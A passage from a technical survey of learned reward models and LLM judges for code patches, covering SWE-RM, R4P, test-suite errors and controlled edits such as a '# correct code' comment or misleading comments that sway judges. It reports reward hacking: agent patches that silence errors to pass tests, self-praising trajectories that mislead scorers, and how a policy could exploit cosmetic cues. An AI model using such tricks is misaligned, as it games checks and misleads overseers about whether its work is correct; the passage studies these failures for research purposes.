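On these benchmarks, SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests. This result is better evidence than the 3-point gain that a scorer could replace tests, because the gain came from using both. But the issues used for training came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and SWE-RM had already learned from test results in both collections. CodeScaler had a similar advantage on DeepCoder.

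The scorer in the last row performed badly. It was poorly calibrated, but it also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 examples, all from one collection.

### R4P: judging patches as a group

Xu and colleagues describe R4P in the October 2025 paper in which they counted tests in pull requests. R4P is a 32-billion-parameter model that takes an issue and four candidate patches, writes out its reasoning and lists the patches it classifies as correct. It is not given tests, a reference patch or a trajectory. Xu and colleagues argue that the patches provide context for one another, because two patches that edit the same lines highlight the detail on which they differ, and patches that edit different files show more of the repository.

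They trained R4P by reinforcement learning, using the share of correct verdicts as the reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict on patch } i \text{ matches the tests}]$$

An answer in the wrong format earns 0. When a model judges one patch at a time, a random guess earns full reward half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer. With four patches, random guesses still earn 0.5 on average but are all correct only once in 16 attempts. Xu and colleagues found that training was smooth with groups of patches but very unstable with single patches.

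Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated R4P's training patches, making six attempts at each of 2,438 issues. Xu and colleagues labelled the patches with tests, so R4P needs tests for training but not for scoring new patches.

On 1,340 patches by four other agents, about half of them correct, R4P's verdicts were right 72.2% of the time. The model it started from reached 61.9% when judging patches in groups and 55.9% when judging them one at a time. GPT-5 scored 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.6%.

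R4P's 72.2% accuracy is less impressive than a comparison with 50% would suggest, because the agents differed in skill. Accepting every patch from the two better agents and rejecting all the others would give about 63%. R4P wasn't told which agent wrote each patch, but agents may have recognisable habits. R4P's accuracy was close to 90% when the four patches in a group were either very similar or very different, and lower in between. The reward for a patch can therefore depend on which patches accompany it, and if all four share a mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

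One of Xu and colleagues' examples shows how R4P goes wrong. The issue involves Django's middleware, the components a web request passes through. A component can opt out while the server starts, but by then Django has already converted its request handler to suit that component, and wrongly keeps the converted version. Two of the patches correctly put the converted handler in a temporary variable and keep it only if the component stays. Another patch creates the component before converting the handler, so the component receives the wrong kind of handler. R4P noted this order, then contradicted itself by stating that the handler was converted before the component received it, and accepted the patch. Its other three verdicts were right, so this answer would have earned 0.75 in training.

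### An agent trained on R4P's verdicts

To see whether 72% accuracy is enough for training, Xu and colleagues built an agent called Mini-SE on the Qwen3-32B model. It can search code, edit files and submit a patch, but cannot run anything. Its reward was 1 if R4P accepted the patch and 0 if not. After fewer than 300 training steps, it resolved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 10 percentage points more than before training. When R4P then chose among 16 patches, it resolved 32.8%.

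The agent's test results improved along with its reward, so there was no sign of severe reward hacking in a run of this length. It is harder to judge how good the reward was, because Xu and colleagues report no run of Mini-SE that used tests as the reward. The training issues came from a collection with working tests, which the team deliberately left unused. Some of the 10 points could also come from learning to use the tools, which almost any sensible reward might teach.

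R4P takes less than a second per patch, while running an issue's tests takes an average of 50 seconds. But its weights stay fixed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts may become less reliable as the policy improves.

### Whether these scorers follow surface cues

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* that scorers that don't run code can be sensitive to surface cues, such as style, instead of whether the code works. They did not test this. They also make a narrower claim, that an agent's written reasoning can sway a scorer too much, and cite an earlier paper that has some evidence for it.

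In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed RLCF, trained a scorer much like SWE-RM on trajectories and patches. Using it to choose among 26 attempts resolved 42.8% of issues. Using a version that saw only the patches resolved 37.6%, although the patch alone determines whether the issue is fixed. They also identified the two passages that received the most attention from the scorer in one wrong attempt it had accepted. In both, the agent was praising its own work. One claimed that it had handled edge cases, and the other began "Great! The fix works."

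This is suggestive, but attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the verdict. The better result with trajectories also shows that they contain useful information, such as the output of commands the agent ran. A direct test would add or remove the agent's claims without changing anything else. If such claims sway the scorer, a policy could learn to exploit that, since it is far easier to claim that a patch works than to write one that does. SWE-RM's input also includes these claims, but they can't mislead R4P because its input contains only the patches.

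Raghavendra and colleagues also withheld trajectories from their scorers. In their method, an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue, weighting each item from 1 to 3. Another model marks each item as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of items met. Using the checklist to choose among 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 54.2% of issues, compared with 50.2% for a model that read the issue and patch and judged directly. Writing the checklist without access to the repository lowered the result by 1.4 points with the same patch generator and 4.0 points with another. So access to the code helps, but these experiments don't show whether the checklist is less sensitive to surface cues. They also didn't use the checklist to train a policy.

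### When the tests are wrong

Running the tests instead of using these scorers would still misjudge some patches, because tests can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. This happens even in SWE-bench Verified, for which OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove problems with unsuitable tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the problems that models usually solve, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

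Other patches pass when they shouldn't. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between the passing patches and the developers' patches. The tests exposed differences in 29.6% of the passing patches, close to the 28.4% that Kachroo and colleagues found for another agent. Of the 77 differing patches they checked by hand, 22 were definitely wrong, 4 were right, and they couldn't decide about the other 51. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and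 that the agents' reported success rates were a little over six percentage points too high.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, SymPy raised an error when creating ordinary points because a check wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch turned it off in that mode. This removed the error and passed the tests, but SymPy would then also accept points that really had imaginary coordinates. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar case in the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when saving a figure with a smaller plot inside it. The patch returned a box of size zero for the smaller plot. This stopped the crash and passed the tests, but the smaller plot was no longer in the correct place in the saved figure.

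Jain, Singh and colleagues found that for most issues, fewer than 20% of model-written tests separated the best-ranked right patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. For a small number of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. Yet combining generated and existing tests with their scorer resolved 51.0% of issues, compared with 43.7% for the tests alone and 42.8% for the scorer alone, so the two methods must often have failed on different patches.

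A scorer trained on test results can learn the tests' mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a patch is right, given everything the scorer can read. Suppose the tests reject right patches with probability $f$ and accept wrong ones with probability $g$. An ideal scorer trained on the results would then return

$$s = p\,(1 - f) + (1 - p)\,g$$

With $f$ = 0.2 and $g$ = 0.1, a patch that is certainly right gets 0.8 and one that is certainly wrong gets 0.1. The scores are no longer calibrated to correctness, but they still rank the patches correctly as long as $f$ and $g$ are the same for every patch. Shum and colleagues hope that a large and varied dataset lets SWE-RM learn well despite faulty labels, which is reasonable for random mistakes like these.

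Many of the mistakes aren't random, though. If tests often pass patches that silence an error instead of fixing its cause, those patches will keep getting the label YES, and more data will only train the scorer to rate them higher. Shum and colleagues removed issues that no attempt had solved, partly because the tests for those issues might be unfair. This removes tests that reject every patch, along with some issues that are merely hard, but it leaves tests that accept incorrect patches.

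The usual metrics of AUC, calibration error and accuracy won't reveal the problem because they treat test results as the right answers. A scorer that correctly rejected the SymPy patch would do worse on them. SWE-RM's combined reward also ranks patches that pass the tests at or above those that fail. A wrong patch that passes gets at least 1, and a right patch that a faulty test rejects gets at most 1, however accurately SWE-RM scores them.

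## Controlled tests: changing how code looks without changing what it does

Much of the evidence that learned scorers respond to appearance is indirect. For example, CodeScaler overrated long programs, but the long and short programs in that comparison solved different problems. A controlled test changes how a program looks but not what it does, then checks whether the score changes. The reverse test breaks the program but barely changes how it looks. Most of these tests cover prompted judges (general-purpose language models asked for a verdict on a program), and fewer cover trained reward models.

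### Six edits that should make no difference

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, worked with C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, with one right and one wrong human-written program per problem. The wrong programs all gave wrong answers, so the judges couldn't reject them for crashing or running out of time. Moon and colleagues removed the existing comments and then made one of six edits:

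- a comment at the top saying "correct code"
- a comment saying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never calls

Six language models then judged the original and edited programs. They saw the task description and the program, but no reference solution, and reasoned in writing before answering "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows how often two of them accepted Python programs:

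| Edit | GPT-4o, right programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
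| Misleading comments | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Across all the judges and languages, the two-word comment caused the largest shift towards "correct", raising Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for correct JavaScript programs from 17.6% to 52.8%. Misleading comments caused the largest shift towards "incorrect", lowering Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance rate for correct Go programs from 55.6% to 24.2%. Naming an expert author had little effect, and adding a single unused function shifted verdicts in no consistent direction.

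These shifts matter for training if a cosmetic edit can raise a wrong program's reward more than fixing it would. This didn't happen with GPT-4o, which accepted 37% of wrong Python programs without edits, 49% with the comment "correct code" added, and 85% of unedited correct programs. It did happen with Llama-3.1-8B in all five languages. In Java, for example, the model accepted 41% of wrong programs with the comment but only 20% of correct programs without it.

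One of the wrong programs concerns power strips. The task is to find how many strips, each with *a* sockets, will turn one wall socket into at least *b* free sockets. In condensed form, with the "correct code" comment added, the program is:

```python
# correct code
a, b = map(int, input().split())
missing = b - a
if missing < 0:
    print(0)
else:
    strips = 1
    while missing > 0:
        missing -= a - 1
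        strips += 1
    print(strips)
```

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, exactly one strip is needed, but the program prints 0. Without the comment, the judge found this error and rejected the program. With the comment, its reasoning still gave 1 as the correct output, but it marked the program correct. Random variable names changed the reasoning itself, which now gave 0 as the correct output.

### Length, model size and attempted remedies

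Moon and colleagues also ran the experiment that CodeScaler's errors call for, though on a different scorer. They made Python programs longer by adding more and more unused functions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each version:

| Unused functions | Average length of wrong programs, in characters | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 576 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
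| 2 | 615 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,501 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,975 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

The judge accepted more than half of the wrong programs when eight unused functions were added to them. These functions came from correct contest solutions, so they added competent-looking code as well as more text. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two effects. Adding plain comments of the same length instead would help separate them.

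Variable names showed a similar pattern. Compared with the original names, random one-letter names made Gemini slightly stricter, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. Long random names make a program harder for people to read, so this leniency probably doesn't reflect readability.

Larger models weren't reliably steadier. Misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. For Llama-3.1, the shift was 19.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version and 11.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the 8-billion-parameter version accepted only 12% to 28% of correct programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. On the "correct code" comment, both larger models were slightly steadier than their smaller versions. All six judges date from early 2025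 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases and work through them before judging. This reduced the effect of misleading comments on correct Python programs from 10.8 points to 3.3, but the effect of the "correct code" comment only fell from 8.4 points to 8.1. Average accuracy on unedited programs also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.75%, mostly because Gemini rejected more correct programs. Gemini predicted each test's output instead of running it. Running the tests would have made comments and variable names irrelevant, although Gemini could still have written a wrong expected output.

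### Judges that lean towards yes or no

The "correct code" comment raised Claude's overall accuracy on Python from 72.5% to 74.1%, even though it carries no information about the code. Claude had been rejecting more than a third of the correct programs, and the comment made it more lenient towards every program. It gained more accuracy by accepting correct programs than it lost by accepting wrong ones.

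Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found strong leanings of this kind in judges that compare two programs. For each contest problem, they randomly took two passing programs and one failing program in each of C++, Java and Python. They labelled two passing programs as equivalent, and a passing and a failing program as non-equivalent. Pairing programs within and across the three languages gave 15 kinds of pair, and they tested nine models on 500 pairs of each kind. The table shows six of the models on pairs in which both programs are in Python:

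| Model | Correct on equivalent pairs | Correct on non-equivalent pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 86.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 93% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50% | 71% | 60.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30% | 76% | 53% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 96% | 6% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 51% |

The two CodeLlama models have nearly the same average, but one accepts almost every pair and the other rejects most pairs, whether or not they are equivalent. Even o4-mini, the best of the nine, wrongly rejects 20% of equivalent pairs and wrongly accepts 7% of non-equivalent ones.

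A high overall accuracy can hide a lean because it depends on the mixture of pairs. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that are equivalent, and let $t$ and $u$ be the judge's accuracy on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,t + (1 - q)\,u$$

A model can be about 90% accurate overall and still often misjudge either correct or incorrect programs, depending on how many of the test pairs are equivalent. If one pair in ten is equivalent, GPT-OSS-20B would reach that accuracy while rejecting a third of the correct programs. Mistral-7B would reach it if nine pairs in ten were equivalent, even though it would accept 98% of the incorrect ones.

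When GRPO uses verdicts as rewards, their usefulness depends on how much more often the judge accepts a right program than a wrong one. This difference, $t + u - 1$, is 0.73 for o4-mini and only 0.02 for Mistral-7B. Leniency cancels out if it applies equally to every program, but not if it depends on a program's appearance, since the programs in a group look different from one another.

### How far similarity sways the verdict

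The model o4-mini recognised between 81% and 85% of equivalent pairs when the two programs were in different languages, and between 80% and 84% when they were in the same language. Programs in different languages share little text, so if o4-mini judged mainly by resemblance, it should have recognised far fewer of the cross-language pairs.

In same-language comparisons, o4-mini responded mostly to whether two programs behaved the same, with a smaller bias towards programs that looked alike. Sun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its answers on about 3,000 pairs, controlling for difficulty, length and programming language. The odds that o4-mini called two programs equivalent were about 43 times lower when they were not equivalent. A one-unit increase in their measure of CodeBLEU similarity raised those odds by 24%.

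o4-mini's ability to tell equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones fell sharply on harder problems. On the easiest problems, it answered "yes" for 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of non-equivalent ones. On the hardest, the figures were 54.2% and 33.3%. This is a problem for learned rewards, because pass/fail rewards are sparsest on hard problems, so a substitute would be most useful there.

The 93% on non-equivalent Python pairs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Different people wrote the passing and failing programs, so the two usually look different, and a judge that labelled pairs non-equivalent just because they looked different would often be right. The figure doesn't show how well o4-mini would catch a near-copy of the reference with one bug. Some labels are also debatable, because Sun and colleagues counted a program as failing if it ran out of time, although it might have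 given the right outputs eventually.

To find out why o4-mini failed, the researchers ran it three times on each of 900 pairs. Its answers varied on 162 pairs (18%), so using it as a reward would add noise even if it had no systematic bias. It was wrong at least twice on 81 pairs. Requiring step-by-step reasoning corrected nine of these, and the researchers examined the other 72 by hand.

The model was at fault in 55 cases. The most common problem, with 21 cases, was losing track of details such as how a variable changed inside a loop. In 11 cases it recognised that both programs used a similar algorithm and checked no further. In another case it overlooked that Java's `binarySearch` can return the position of any matching item when a list contains duplicates.

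In the remaining 17 cases, the model's answer was defensible and the error was in the label. Thirteen of these involved problems with several valid outputs, so two correct programs could print different answers. The newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also got 24 of the 81 pairs wrong, although both got 19 others right.

### Small changes that break a program

The reverse test starts with matching programs and changes one so that it behaves differently. SeqCoBench, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues used for comparison, includes pairs made this way, for example by flipping an operator, along with pairs whose edits preserve behaviour, such as renaming a function. o4-mini was right on 97% of a balanced sample of 500 pairs. A strong judge can therefore catch many one-operator bugs that would barely change a similarity score. But the programs average fewer than eight lines, so there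 is little code to trace.

Li and colleagues report a less reassuring example from EquiBench, with two programs in CUDA, a language for graphics processors, which run many threads at once. One of the programs uses synchronisation barriers, which make each thread wait until the others have caught up. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged the two programs equivalent. Li and colleagues then deleted a barrier, so that some threads could read data before others had finished writing it, and o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. It made the same mistake when they deleted a different barrier instead. It could identify both bugs and explain them correctly, but only after a hint about the missing barriers.

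EquiBench as a whole covers six kinds of pair in four languages. The best of the 17 models tested, o3-mini, was 78.0% accurate. Kachroo and colleagues found many wrong labels among its contest pairs, but two other categories rest on firmer ground. In one, a compiler rearranged CUDA programs to run faster. In the other, an optimiser rewrote short programs in x86-64 assembly, a low-level processor language, and formally verified the equivalent versions. These rewrites change a program's structure heavily, and the models often rejected them:

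| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, non-equivalent | x86-64, equivalent | x86-64, non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |

The figures are the share of each kind of pair that the model judged correctly. The non-equivalent CUDA pairs were easy because Li and colleagues took them from unrelated programs. For x86-64, the non-equivalent versions were failed attempts to rewrite the same program, so the nearly perfect scores there are better evidence that the model can recognise non-equivalent code. But o3-mini also rejected about three in ten versions that the optimiser had proved equivalent.

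Changing names mattered much less than changing structure. Averaged over the 17 models, accuracy was 76.4% on pairs that differed only in variable names and 67.3% on independently written programs. Renaming the variables in the independently written programs barely changed accuracy (67.0%). Moon and colleagues' judges were more sensitive to names, perhaps because they had no second program for comparison.

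*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to group programs written for the same problem by whether they did the same thing. When it labelled two programs equivalent, running them confirmed this 93% to 97% of the time. That figure would be less impressive if most of the pairs were equivalent anyway, as can happen when one model repeatedly solves an easy problem. Models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another did far worse, putting most programs for a problem into a single group even when the programs behaved differently.

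### Trained reward models under the same kind of edit

A trained reward model may not share a prompted judge's weaknesses. *reWordBench* is the closest test of trained reward models. It is by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built the adversarial critic. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and edited both answers in ways that should leave the ranking unchanged.

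For Python, each pair contains a right program and a wrong one that can look nearly the same. In one example, the task is to keep only the integers in a list. The right program returns the filtered list, while the wrong one builds the filtered list and then returns the original. Wu and colleagues made four kinds of edit to such pairs:

- They shortened the variable names and removed unnecessary spaces in both programs.
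- They put the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs.
- They put "# bad" after every line of the right program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.
- They pasted the wrong program after the end of the right one, and the right program after the end of the wrong one.

When each of two programs is pasted after the other's return statement, the pasted code never runs. Both texts then contain the same two programs in opposite orders, so a scorer must identify where execution stops to distinguish them.

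Ten of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench all became less accurate after the edits, across chat, safety, mathematics and code. Seven of these models output a score directly, and three choose between two answers. The more adversarial edits often pushed accuracy below 50%, which means that the models preferred the worse answer more often than not. Among the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original answers was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 kinds of edit.

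Wu and colleagues then tried to train a steadier reward model. Let $r(x, y)$ be its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $s$ be the human rating, and let $\tilde{y}$ be a paraphrase of $y$. They minimised

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The second term penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. With $\alpha$ set to 10, this penalty has ten times the weight of the error in the rating. On the mathematics and code pairs, the edits reduced the ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.6% to 65.9%, and that of the model trained with the penalty from 84.9% to 69.1%. The second model was trained only on paraphrased conversations, so the improvement carried over to kinds of edit that were not in its training data. An equivalent method for code could use renamed or reformatted programs, which a tool can produce without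 changing what the program does.

These were general-purpose reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also tests general-purpose models, using the same benchmark to compare other ways of making them robust. No test of this kind appears to have covered a reward model trained for code, such as AceCodeRM, CodeScaler or SWE-RM. CodeScaler was trained on many pairs of right and wrong programs, which could have stopped comments and names from affecting its scores. But it started from a general-purpose reward model and may have kept that model's weaknesses.

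### Whether a policy would find the weakness

The edits show that verdicts change with appearance, but researchers chose them and added them by hand, so they don't show that a policy would learn to exploit this during training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes. A policy would almost never name a variable with 24 random letters, so it would be unlikely to discover that some judges reward such names. Confident comments, extra helper functions and longer programs are common in generated code, so they are more plausible ways for a policy to hack the reward.

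Whether such a habit spreads also depends on what else varies within a group. As the judge, GPT-4o would still be much more likely to accept a correct program without the comment than a wrong one with it. But if the policy can't solve a problem, every attempt is wrong, and the comment may be the most consistent difference between attempts with higher and lower rewards. Training would then favour the comment, and the habit could carry over to other problems.

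RLCF's policy made trivial errors when it was trained with the discriminator alone, and training with SkyworkRM collapsed, but neither experiment traced the failure to a surface feature that the policy had learned to exploit. Wu and colleagues come closer to linking a reward model's robustness to the quality of a policy's output. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, used a reward model to select the best, and fine-tuned a policy on the selected answers. A language-model judge preferred the outputs of the policy trained with the more robust reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. However, the fine-tuning prompts were general rather than programming problems, and the method used one round of selection rather than continued reinforcement learning.

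A direct experiment would first measure how much each edit changes a code reward model's scores. Researchers would then train one policy on the model's scores and another on test results, and count how often each edited feature appeared in their programs during training. If confident comments became more common only in the policy trained on scores, that would suggest that training had exploited the reward model's sensitivity to them. Researchers could then remove the comments from that policy's final programs and rescore the programs. The drop in score would show how much of the reward came from the comments, and a separate set of tests would show whether the programs had improved.

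Researchers could also train a third policy whose programs are automatically cleaned up before scoring, by deleting comments, standardising variable names and removing functions that are never called. If this policy wrote correct programs more often than the one trained on ordinary scores, the surface features had been harming training. Moon and colleagues found that renaming variables can itself change a verdict, but applying the same rule to every program in a group should cancel much of that effect. The clean-up wouldn't turn a loop into recursion, so a scorer that penalises unusual but correct structures would still do so.
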